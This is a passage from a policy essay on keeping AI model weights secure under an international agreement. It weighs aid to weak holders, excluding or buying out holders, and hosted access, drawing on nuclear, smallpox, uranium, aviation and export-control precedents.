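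Economists have recognized this motive for decades. Vicary wrote in 1990 that, under some circumstances, transfers for weakest-link goods "involve no altruism on the part of donors". *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) quotes the remark and gives the control of contagious disease as an example, since an infection that one poor country fails to contain can spread to rich ones.

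A small gift is sometimes enough to get every party to secure its weights. In the earlier example of five parties with different security costs, nobody would start if the first party's cost was 85 and security was worth only 82 to it. A gift of 4 to that party would start the cascade. Once all five were secure, security would be worth 200 to the first party, so it would keep paying without further help.

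The donors still have to decide who pays, since each could free-ride on the others' aid.

### Gifts of money and gifts in kind

A donor can give money, which the recipient may spend as it likes, or pay directly for security in the recipient's country. Vicary and Sandler (2002), in *Weakest-link public goods*, compared the two. Lei and colleagues use a model with the same structure, in which two countries divide their wealth between private consumption and a shared good. The weakest-link rule sets the amount of the good, G. Country i's satisfaction is:

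u_i = A · c_i^(1−α) · G^α

Here c_i is its private consumption, A sets the scale, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how much it cares about the shared good. Each country would like to spend a fraction α of its wealth on the good, but anything it spends beyond the other country's level would be wasted. Without aid, the poorer country's wealth therefore sets the level for both.

Now let the richer country give money before they both decide what to contribute. An extra unit of wealth in the poorer country costs the richer one 1 + α units, because it gives away one unit and then spends α at home to match the recipient's higher contribution. With these preferences, the richer country does best to spend the fraction α of their combined wealth in this way. It should therefore keep giving until the poorer country's share of that wealth reaches:

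β₀ = α / (1 + α)

Lei and colleagues set α at two-thirds, which makes β₀ 40%. If the poorer country already has more than 40%, the richer country loses more than it gains by making a gift.

Suppose two countries have 10 units of wealth between them and the poorer one has 1.75. Without aid, it spends 1.17 on security, which limits both countries to that level. The richer country's best gift is 2.25 units of money. The recipient consumes a third of the gift and puts the rest into security, which raises the security level to 2.67.

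Aid in kind has the same effect as money in this case. The donor pays for 2.25 units of security in the poorer country, whose government then cuts its own security spending from 1.17 to 0.42, so a third of the aid ends up funding private consumption. But the security level more than doubles, and the donor is better off than if it had given nothing.

The two kinds of aid differ when the recipient is very poor.

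| Poorer country's share of combined wealth | Gift of money | Gift in kind |
|---|---|---|
| More than 40% | Not worthwhile for the donor | Not worthwhile for the donor |
| About 14% to 40% | Security level of 2.67 | Security level of 2.67; the recipient cuts its own spending |
| Less than about 14% | Security level of 2.67 | Security level of 2.87 to 3.33; the recipient spends nothing |

Lei and colleagues tested the model on 140 students in New Zealand, most of whom could use only one of the two kinds of aid. The students played in fixed pairs for 30 rounds, with 10 units per pair. The gap was small in some pairs (6.25 against 3.75) and large in others (8.25 against 1.75). Since players could give and contribute only whole units, the model predicted a security level of 3 in every case. The averages for the last 20 rounds were lower:

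| Gap in wealth | Money | In kind |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.42 | 2.20 |
| Large | 2.46 | 2.77 |

When the gap between richer and poorer players was large, poorer players who received money consumed too much of it. When the gap was small, players failed to match each other's contributions more often if help was given in kind, which wasted part of their spending. In a separate test, richer players could choose how to give, and they preferred to give in kind even when the gap was small.

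For an AI agreement, this favours giving equipment and services to a small state with little money. The case for sending money to China is weak, since the government can afford guards and secure buildings. China would gain more from things that are hard to buy, such as a rival's knowledge of who is trying to break in. The model also leaves out the main worry about helping a rival, that the recipient may use the help against the donor.

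### What help could include

Parties could give several kinds of help, and each could also benefit the recipient in ways the donor doesn't want. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Form of help | Helps the recipient attack others? | Helps it hide violations? | Helps it build stronger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public guides and plans for responding to incidents | Hardly | Hardly | No |
| Warnings about thieves and software flaws | Yes, until others repair the flaw | Hardly | No |
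| Methods for vetting staff | No | Yes, by screening out people who might talk to inspectors | No |
| Secure storage for encryption keys, and limits on outgoing data | No | Somewhat | No |
| AI chips with built-in protection | Yes, by running hacking models | Yes | Yes |
| AI tools that find software flaws | Yes | Hardly | Possibly, through distillation |
| Teams that attempt a theft as a test | Yes, by teaching their methods | Somewhat, by revealing what outsiders can detect | No |

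Public guides are the easiest place to start. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked an open collection of trusted tools and guidance as the most cost-effective measure they considered, and incident response plans as the third most cost-effective. A government can publish both without negotiating with anyone, and every holder with weak security can use them.

Warnings are more valuable, but they reveal information about the donor's intelligence. If the United States warns China that a certain group has broken into a Chinese laboratory, China learns what American intelligence can see. The donor can reduce this problem by describing the flaw and how to fix it without explaining how it learned about the attack.

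AI tools that find security flaws are harder to share, because the recipient could also use them to find flaws in other people's systems. The donor could instead run the tool itself and send only the repairs. This works for widely used software that both countries can examine, but to get repairs for a laboratory's private systems, the recipient would have to show its rival the code.

Security hardware is easier to share if it is separate from the chips that run AI models. A device that stores keys or limits outgoing data adds no computing power, whereas a shipment of secure AI chips could ease the shortage that holds a rival back. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so it would be unlikely to give China those chips to improve its security.

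In *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), RAND is wary of technical help in general, because methods that make AI safer often make it more capable too. Training that teaches a model one set of values can also teach it another, and a test of a model's hacking ability can help a developer train that ability. Better safety can also encourage risk-taking, as better brakes may encourage a driver to go faster. RAND therefore thinks it may be safer to cooperate on matters such as risk management and incident reporting, where the United States could learn from China's experience with its reporting rules.

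These worries apply more to safety research than to protecting weights, because a locked room or an encrypted file does not make a model more capable. RAND considers the objection that Chinese researchers would discover most safety techniques anyway, and replies that a lead of even a few months could matter in a fast race. Such a lead would matter less during a pause. But the comparison with brakes still partly holds, because a government that trusts its security may decide to keep a dangerous model it would otherwise have deleted.

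### American aid to the former Soviet Union

After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, Congress feared that the collapsing Soviet state would lose control of its nuclear weapons. That November it authorized up to $400 million from the defence budget to help secure, move and destroy them. This began the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, also called Nunn-Lugar after the senators who proposed it.

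The effort lasted more than two decades and spread to several departments. Congress gave the Energy Department around $6.4 billion to protect nuclear material between the 1993 and 2014 financial years, an average of about $290 million a year (Congressional Research Service, *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*, 2015). For 2013, the Obama administration still requested around $880 million for all such programmes in the former Soviet states (Congressional Research Service, *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*).

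DTRA, the Defense Department agency that runs the department's part of the programme, claims these results, among others:

- better security at 24 storage sites for nuclear weapons
- more than 600 shipments of warheads to safer storage or to destruction
- an electronic inventory of weapons in place of paper records
- civilian jobs for more than 22,000 former weapons scientists
- the destruction of 2,531 missiles, including all those in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine

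These figures come from the agency itself and count the work done, not the thefts it prevented, which nobody can observe directly. The Congressional Research Service notes that success became harder to measure as the programmes shifted from destroying weapons to training people. The success of AI security aid would be hard to measure from the start, since most of the aid would be training, software and advice.

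Access to Russian sites caused constant trouble. American rules required officials to check that Russia was using the equipment as intended, but Russia kept them out of many sites in its nuclear weapons complex. The United States therefore knew little about how well Russia protected the material there. Russian officials complained that Americans had extensive access to Russian sites and offered nothing similar in return.

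Russia accepted these terms when its economy was extremely weak. By 2012 it could pay for much of the work itself, and it let the main agreement expire in June 2013. In late 2014, the year of its aggression against Ukraine, it also refused further American help with protecting weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. A rich AI power would probably never accept such one-sided terms, so reciprocal visits or help through a third country would be more likely to be accepted.

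What donors should give also depends on what happens when the programme ends. A fence works for years after its donors have left, whereas a computer network soon becomes unsafe without updates. A recipient of AI security aid would therefore need its own trained staff and the right to repair and update whatever it received.

The United States persuaded others to share the cost. In 2002 it pledged $10 billion over ten years, and the other members of the G8 group of large economies agreed to raise up to $10 billion more. The State Department later put total spending at $21 billion. Each donor chose its own projects, so countries could share the cost without agreeing on a single plan.

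### Pakistan and the locks on warheads

The United States helped Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons after the attacks of September 2001, but on a much smaller scale and in secret. Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007) summarizes a New York Times report that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million over six years, or about $17 million a year. According to Reuters' *U.S. helps Pakistan protect nuclear arms*, the money paid for training Pakistani staff in the United States and building a training centre in Pakistan that was still far from ready.

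It is unclear how well the aid to Pakistan worked. Pakistan was reluctant to reveal important details about its arsenal, and American officials and experts debated whether this had made the aid less effective. A donor that doesn't know where the weapons are, or how their owner guards them, cannot tell whether its money goes to the weakest site. Developers and governments would be just as reluctant to tell a rival where they keep their weights.

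The Bush administration also considered giving Pakistan permissive action links, devices that prevent a nuclear weapon from detonating without the right codes. It decided against this, although the United States had earlier helped France and Russia with sensitive matters of nuclear security, according to a New York Times report quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007). American officials also feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness, RAND notes. Pakistani officials suspected that American devices might contain a hidden switch for disabling their warheads, the New York Times reported.

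Sealed security equipment for AI would raise the same suspicion. China would reasonably wonder whether an American device installed next to its best weights could copy them or shut them down. An open design that Chinese engineers could inspect and build themselves would be easier to accept. Giving money instead would avoid the problem, but the recipient could spend it on something else, including more chips.

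### Contacts between experts

During the Cold War, the United States shared warhead-lock technology with its main rival, the Soviet Union, to reduce the risk of an accidental or unauthorized launch. RAND attributes this partly to earlier contact between the two countries' experts. It argues that a lack of such contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, even though other conditions tended to favour sharing.

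The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines these decisions in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) and argues that what a rival can share depends on the technology. A simple idea can be shared in a speech or a document, but a complex system requires knowledge that experts pass on by working together, which is hard for rivals unless their experts already trust one another.

There are too few cases to show how much this trust matters by itself. American and Pakistani weapons experts had little contact, but the two countries also had conflicting fears about what the locks would do. Still, types of AI aid can be ordered by how much trust they need. A government can send a warning about a software flaw to people it has never met. Helping to build an isolated network that could resist a leading state would require engineers to work for months inside the recipient's most sensitive buildings.

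Past cooperation between the United States and China gives some reason for hope, but it has been fragile. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that scientific exchanges began after the political opening of the early 1970s, and that work on nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil nuclear safety and security soon followed. In 2016, the two countries opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing.

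Competition between them has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats. Experts still met at the centre on 28 and 29 July 2026, as part of a series of unofficial talks that began in 2018. Relationships between experts can therefore continue despite a dispute between governments, though experts alone can't deliver equipment or share secret warnings.

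### How weights differ from nuclear material

Nuclear security aid benefited from plutonium and warheads being physical objects. Officials can count them, and a shortage is evidence of theft. When a train takes a warhead from a poorly secured storage site to a well-secured one, the first site no longer has it. When a donor pays for better protection at a site, everything stored there becomes safer.

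Weights have none of these advantages. Counting them does not reveal theft, and a holder that moves its weights to a secure site may forget a copy at the old one. The donor could then pay for the new site while the least secure copy stayed where it was. An electronic inventory was one of many improvements in Russia, but for AI it would have to come first. It would still list only the copies that the holder knew about and was willing to declare.

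Other differences make AI aid easier. Every holder can use the same software fix or network design at little extra cost, while a guard or a fence protects only one place. Deleting a surplus copy is almost free, unlike destroying a missile. Only a handful of parties hold frontier weights, whereas the Soviet Union left behind about 30,000 nuclear weapons, according to DTRA.

The jobs programme may have a close parallel in AI. A pause on frontier training would leave many engineers with less work, and some of them would know how a laboratory stores and protects its weights. A party that couldn't pay them might lose them to a defector. Donors could fund research on AI safety or security in the recipient's country, which would employ these people and produce something useful. But it would also keep their skills fresh, which would help the party if it later decided to cheat.

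### Whether aid rewards neglect

A party that expects others to pay for its security has less reason to spend its own money on it. In the model, where total wealth is 10 units, the donor gives 2.25 units to a country with 1.75 units of wealth, but only 1 unit to a country with 3. A government can therefore get more help by hiding how much it can afford.

Refusing aid to a party that has neglected its security is also hard. In the five-holder example, a strong party would benefit just as much from fixing the fifth holder's security, whatever the reason for its weakness. The fifth holder's government may know this and wait for aid.

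Donors can limit the problem by setting terms in advance. They could pay only for improvements beyond what the party was already doing before anyone proposed the aid. They could also require the party to match each payment, and release the next one only after checking that the party has met the terms. Lei and colleagues tested only unconditional gifts, so conditional aid might have worked better than their results suggest. If the party is a profitable developer, it would be simpler for its own government to require the spending, and for donors to reserve foreign aid for secrets and skills that the developer can't buy.

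States might also acquire frontier weights to qualify for help. In the five-holder example, ten new holders at 2% each would have to join to cancel the benefit of securing the weakest one. During a race, a state might have other reasons to want its own model, and a promise of aid would make acquiring one more attractive. During a pause, a state could become a holder only by being given a copy or stealing one. An agreement could forbid such gifts and limit aid to holders that had weights when it was signed.

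While the former Soviet Union was receiving aid, the number of nuclear-armed states there fell, because Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons on their territory. Aid was only one reason, but the example at least shows that donors can pay for removal as well as protection. Removing weights is harder to confirm than removing warheads, however, so donors to an AI programme would have less assurance of getting what they paid for.

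### Aid for AI security so far

There appears to be no public case of a government paying to protect a rival's model weights, and no detailed proposal from 2025 or 2026 to do so. This is only weak evidence that no government has done it, since the Pakistani programme ran for six years before the press reported its cost. RAND's January 2025 commentary comes close to such a proposal by citing warhead locks as a precedent for helping China with AI safety, but it does not propose providing equipment or money for security.

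Existing proposals mostly concern help within one country. *AI Security Priorities* calls for governments to share classified warnings with their own developers, to help them vet staff, and to invest in protection that no company could justify on commercial grounds. A treaty could extend each of these to other parties, but sharing classified warnings would be much harder with a rival than with a domestic company.

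RAND's SL3 standard and its draft for SL5 are public, so Chinese developers can already use them as easily as American ones. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 could also carry warnings about flaws in software that both countries use. Such warnings would take little effort and not require either side to let the other into its laboratories.

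## Excluding parties that cannot meet the minimum

Some parties will refuse help with security, and others will accept it but still fall short of the minimum. The other members could expel such a party, or let it stay if it gives up its frontier weights. These two measures have very different effects on the risk of theft.

### Expelling a state or removing its weights

An expelled state keeps its copies of the weights but no longer has to admit inspectors, report thefts or meet the security minimum. In the five-holder example, expelling the weakest holder's state left the risk unchanged. In practice the risk would probably rise, because the state would lose any aid that was improving its security.

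States outside an agreement cause other problems too. In an online post defending its draft treaty, MIRI warns that they can attract researchers from member states, and that a member could secretly move forbidden research to their territory. MIRI's main remedy is to deny these states AI chips and the equipment for making them. Chips break down and become obsolete, so a state that can't replace them should gradually lose computing power. But model weights don't wear out, so a state expelled from the agreement might have few working chips ten years later and still have a perfect copy of its model for someone to steal.

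Excluding a party from custody removes the weak link if the party gives up every copy. The other members would have to persuade, pay or force it to do so. Force is the least promising option, because bombing a data centre does not destroy copies stored elsewhere. Sanctions leave the decision to the sanctioned government. MIRI cites North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, as an example of how the world can respond to such a state, but North Korea still has the weapons despite severe sanctions.

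Payment could work if a copy is worth less to its owner than its removal is worth to everyone else. Suppose a party values its own copy at $1 billion a year. Network access to an equally good model would provide 90% of that benefit, but each year there is a 10% chance that the host cuts the party off for the whole year. That access is therefore worth $810 million a year on average. If the party also saves $50 million a year on guarding the weights, it should accept $140 million a year to give up its copy. In the five-holder example, removal would save each strong party about $1.8 billion a year if a theft cost it $10 billion. These numbers are invented, and a government that considers a frontier model essential to its survival may refuse any price.

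### How 75 smallpox laboratories became two

In 1975, when the World Health Organization (WHO) was close to eradicating smallpox, 75 laboratories had stocks of the virus. An escape from any of them could have brought the disease back. According to the official history, *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (Fenner and colleagues, 1988), WHO wrote to governments and to 823 laboratories to find out who had the virus. It then asked nearly all the holders to destroy their stocks or send them to an approved centre.

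| Date | Laboratories known to have the virus |
|---|---|
| 1975 | 75 |
| End of 1977 | 18 |
| End of 1978 | 13 |
| End of 1979 | 7 |
| End of 1981 | 4 |
| End of 1983 | 2 |

Most directors gave up the virus without much resistance. By July 1977, 57 of the 74 directors WHO had asked had agreed to destroy or transfer it. Many laboratories had kept the virus only to compare it with samples from suspected cases, and eradication was making that unnecessary.

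An accident persuaded several of the others to give up the virus. In August 1978, ten months after the last natural case, smallpox broke out in Birmingham, England, where a university laboratory worked with the virus. Two people fell ill, and one of them, a medical photographer, died. The head of the laboratory killed himself. The outbreak strongly influenced laboratory directors elsewhere in Europe, and five of the eight European laboratories that still had the virus disposed of it by the end of 1979. Arita and Breman (1979), in *Evaluation of smallpox vaccination policy*, called the remaining stocks a real danger to eradication and reported a target of no more than four laboratories by 1980, which WHO reached a year late.

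An AI agreement should not wait for a warning like the Birmingham outbreak. Health workers stopped that outbreak from spreading, but nobody can contain stolen weights once a thief has shared them.

South Africa kept its virus until December 1983. *Post-Eradication Operations*, another chapter of the history, explains that its health officials feared their country's political isolation would make it hard to diagnose a suspected case. Their fears eased when the virologist Keith Dumbell made available cloned fragments of the virus's DNA, which were useful for diagnosis but could not reproduce. South Africa then destroyed its stocks in his presence. The fragments gave it a safe substitute that it could keep at home, which network access to a model would not provide.

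WHO never found all the laboratory stocks of smallpox virus. Several virologists discovered that they still had some after declaring in good faith that they had none. Other stocks turned up in California and Tanzania in 1979, and in 2014 staff found six forgotten vials at a US government research campus near Washington. A forgotten copy of model weights on an old drive would be at least as easy to miss.

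### Taking back highly enriched uranium

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union supplied highly enriched uranium, some of it suitable for bombs, to research reactors in dozens of countries. They and their successors later tried to get it back. By NTI's count, more than 50 countries had at least a kilogram of weapons-usable nuclear material in 1992, and only 22 did in 2018.

Countries gave up highly enriched uranium mainly in return for money and substitutes. In November 1994, Kazakhstan let the United States fly out about 600 kilograms of Soviet-made uranium that it did not need and could not guard well, and received roughly $25 million in cash and aid. Ukraine had given up more than 230 kilograms by March 2012, and the United States supplied safer fuel and helped build a new research facility in Kharkiv. Many reactors can run on uranium that is unsuitable for bombs,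 so their operators could give up the dangerous fuel and continue their research. The United States also used its position as a supplier, through a 1992 law that largely limited its exports of highly enriched fuel to reactors whose operators had agreed to convert to the safer fuel.

Some governments used the material to bargain. Libya left 5.2 kilograms in casks at a nuclear site for a month in late 2009 during a quarrel with the United States, then let Russia take it. Belarus agreed in December 2010 to give up its stock but suspended the arrangement the following August, after new American sanctions. South Africa has kept about 220 kilograms from its former weapons programme despite repeated American requests.

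Buying weights would be harder because the seller could secretly keep a copy, so a single payment like Kazakhstan's would be risky. The buyers could instead pay each year and stop if they learned of a hidden copy, but this would only deter a seller that expected to be caught.

### Ratings that restrict airlines

Since 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed whether other governments supervise their airlines to the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization. The FAA puts countries that pass in Category 1 and those that fail in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country may continue existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines may not sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers.

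| Country | Lost Category 1 | Regained it |
|---|---|---|
| India | January 2014 | April 2015 |
| Mexico | May 2021 | September 2023 |
| Thailand | December 2015 | April 2025 |

Access to the American market gave these countries a reason to improve. India approved 75 more full-time inspectors, and the FAA gave Mexico technical help. All three remained members of the international organization, so the United States could pressure them without ending cooperation. The rating has little effect on a country whose airlines don't want to fly to the United States.

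The FAA rates governments on how they supervise airlines, so a well-run airline suffers if its regulator is weak. An AI agreement could rate parties in a similar way and withhold benefits from those below the minimum. But it couldn't copy the rule that protects existing flights, because a thief could steal the weights a party already has. Withholding technical help with security would also be counterproductive. Penalties would have to restrict something else, such as trade or access to other parties' models.

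### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States briefly adopted a form of exclusion from custody for AI. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips and for the unpublished weights of certain advanced models, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). The control on weights began at 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit on new training in MIRI's draft.

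The conditions for exporting model weights depended first on the recipient's country. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, an exception let exporters send weights without a licence to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent company, in the United States or 18 allied and partner countries. Most other recipients faced a presumption that the government would refuse a licence. The rule also set security conditions for the sites where recipients could store the weights and expanded a programme for approving data centres abroad.

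A very secure company in the wrong country would therefore have had little chance of receiving weights. This is partly reasonable, since a government can force a company in its territory to hand over a model. But an agreement meant to remove weak links would have to put security first, because allies can also be careless.

The rule did not last long enough for anyone to tell whether it improved security. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025). Two days before the deadline, the new Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the requirements would burden American companies and harm relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

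The same November rule introduced controls on remote access to chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide companies based in China or other restricted countries with more computing power than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The rule also covers access through intermediaries and access by companies whose ultimate parent is in a restricted country.

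That last provision addresses a common way around country-based rules. In July 2026, the Atlantic Council, an American research organization, highlighted a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. It compared this to spyware companies setting up subsidiaries abroad to escape export controls. An agreement that barred a party from custody of the weights would also have to cover its firms' foreign subsidiaries, or the weights could move to one of them.

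### Eighteen days of restricted access

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals. The order covered people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

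Amazon researchers found a way to get past some of Fable's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It nevertheless trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models and faster warnings about ways around their safeguards.

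The government let some American organizations use Mythos again on 26 June, around 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable became available again worldwide the next day.

The directive restricted access but did not change custody. Anthropic kept the weights throughout, so they were no harder to steal while its customers were locked out. The episode is better evidence of what a party would risk by giving up its own weights and relying on someone else's.

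### Hosted access as compensation

Hosted access lets a party use a model over a network while another holder keeps the weights. It is the obvious way to compensate a party for giving up custody. MIRI's post proposes a similar incentive for joining the coalition, which is access to its computing clusters for beneficial uses. WHO made a comparable offer to scientists outside the approved smallpox centres, who could use a centre's facilities for WHO-approved experiments without keeping the virus themselves.

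A shared reserve of smallpox vaccine also helped countries give up their own supplies. WHO stored it in Switzerland for about $24,000 a year, including testing, and could send doses anywhere within 24 hours. According to *Post-Eradication Operations*, the reserve made it much easier for countries to stop vaccinating and making vaccine. But countries expected never to need the reserve, whereas a party would rely on a hosted model every day.

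The June directive showed how suddenly a host can cut off its users. Customers around the world lost both models on the day the order arrived, although the dispute was between one company and its own government. A party would worry more about the timing of a cutoff than about losing eighteen days of access, which is about 5% of a year. A rival could end access during a trade dispute or a military crisis, when the party most needed the model. The party might also have dismissed the engineers who could have run a replacement.

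Hosted access also reduces users' privacy. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. A host also needs to examine queries to detect distillation by an excluded party, and these can reveal a company's research or a government's plans. Giving users more privacy makes misuse harder to detect.

An agreement could reduce the risk of a cut-off by requiring a host to give notice and get the consent of several parties before ending access. It could also guarantee access through two existing holders in rival countries. If each independently had a 10% chance of cutting the party off in a given year, the chance of both doing so would be 1%. This would require no new copy of the weights, but two foreign governments could then see the party's queries. An international body could also hold the weights, but its copy would need protection like any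 other.

### The objection from those without weights

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognizes only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The other parties promised not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment by all parties to pursue negotiations on disarmament. India refused to join, and Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, described the arrangement as "nuclear apartheid" after India's nuclear tests in 1998.

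Exclusion from custody could look much the same. A few rich states would keep the most capable models and decide who could use them, because they had raced ahead before the agreement. Other states would have reason to doubt any promise that this arrangement was temporary, given the history of the last smallpox stocks. An expert committee recommended in 1986 that the United States and the Soviet Union destroy them. WHO records that its member states decided in 1996 that the stocks should be destroyed in June 1999, but the United States and Russia still have the virus.

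Supporters of exclusion can reply that a security rule need not permanently favour anyone. The nuclear treaty divides states by a date that none of them can change. A security minimum would let any holder that met it keep its weights, and would exclude even a rich state that failed. States without weights would also gain, because a stolen model could harm them as much as anyone. Nearly every state joined the nuclear treaty despite its unequal terms, partly because each wanted its neighbours not to acquire nuclear weapons.

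This reply is weaker during a pause, because a state without a frontier model could then lawfully get one only by receiving a copy, which would add to the risk. In practice, the rule would exclude these states even though it is open to everyone in principle. Rich states would also probably write the standard, which they could most easily afford to meet.

The holders could make the bargain fairer by committing to provide hosted access, reduce their own copies, and delete the weights or place them under joint control by an agreed date. The smallpox deadlines suggest that the agreement would need a penalty for missing that date. The objection also matters in practice, since the United States cited resentment of second-tier status as one reason for dropping the Diffusion Rule.

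### When the weakest holder is in a great power

Expelling the United States or China would destroy most of the agreement's value, even if inspectors found that the least secure holder of dangerous weights was in one of them. The public evidence does not show which country it would more likely be. Scher and colleagues regard both as essential to an agreement and argue that it must accommodate their strategic interests. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Either government would know how much the agreement depended on its membership, so it would not take a threat of expulsion seriously.

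The other parties could not easily buy a great power's model weights or force it to hand them over. A great power has plenty of money, can retaliate, and would not want to depend on a model in its rival's data centre. It might give up custody of its weights if its rival did the same, but each would suspect the other of keeping a copy.

A government could instead exclude domestic holders with weak security. The United States kept the smallpox virus, but the US Army's medical research institute and a private culture collection transferred their stocks to the approved centre in Atlanta. An AI agreement could similarly let each great power keep custody of models, but only at one or two sites that met the minimum. Domestic companies that lost their copies could still use the models through hosted access.

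Suppose a great power has five holders, each with a 10% yearly risk of theft. If thieves attack all of them independently, the chance of at least one theft is 41% a year. Moving the weights to one of these sites and deleting every other copy would lower that chance to 10%, even if the site became no more secure. If only one thief makes one attempt a year, the risk is 10% before and after the move. The move would then help only if the remaining site were better protected, especially since it would be a more tempting target. The companies would resist losing control of their most valuable asset, but their own government would be making the demand and could compensate them.

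Other parties could encourage this with penalties short of expulsion. The United States downgraded the aviation ratings of India and Mexico, both important partners, without breaking off relations. A great power below the security floor could lose access to other parties' hosted models until it closed its weakest sites. Losing access would matter only if it wanted those models, and it might retaliate in kind.

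Both great powers could also agree to delete their most dangerous models, or to start the pause before anyone trained such a model. A thief would have less to steal, even from a poorly protected holder. Starting the pause early is more reliable because deletion is hard to prove.

If the great power refused all of this, the others would have to decide whether an agreement with a known weak link was better than none. With a 10% yearly risk of theft from that country alone, the chance of no theft there would be 59% over five years and 35% over ten. Such an agreement could still provide valuable time, though perhaps not the decades a halt might need.
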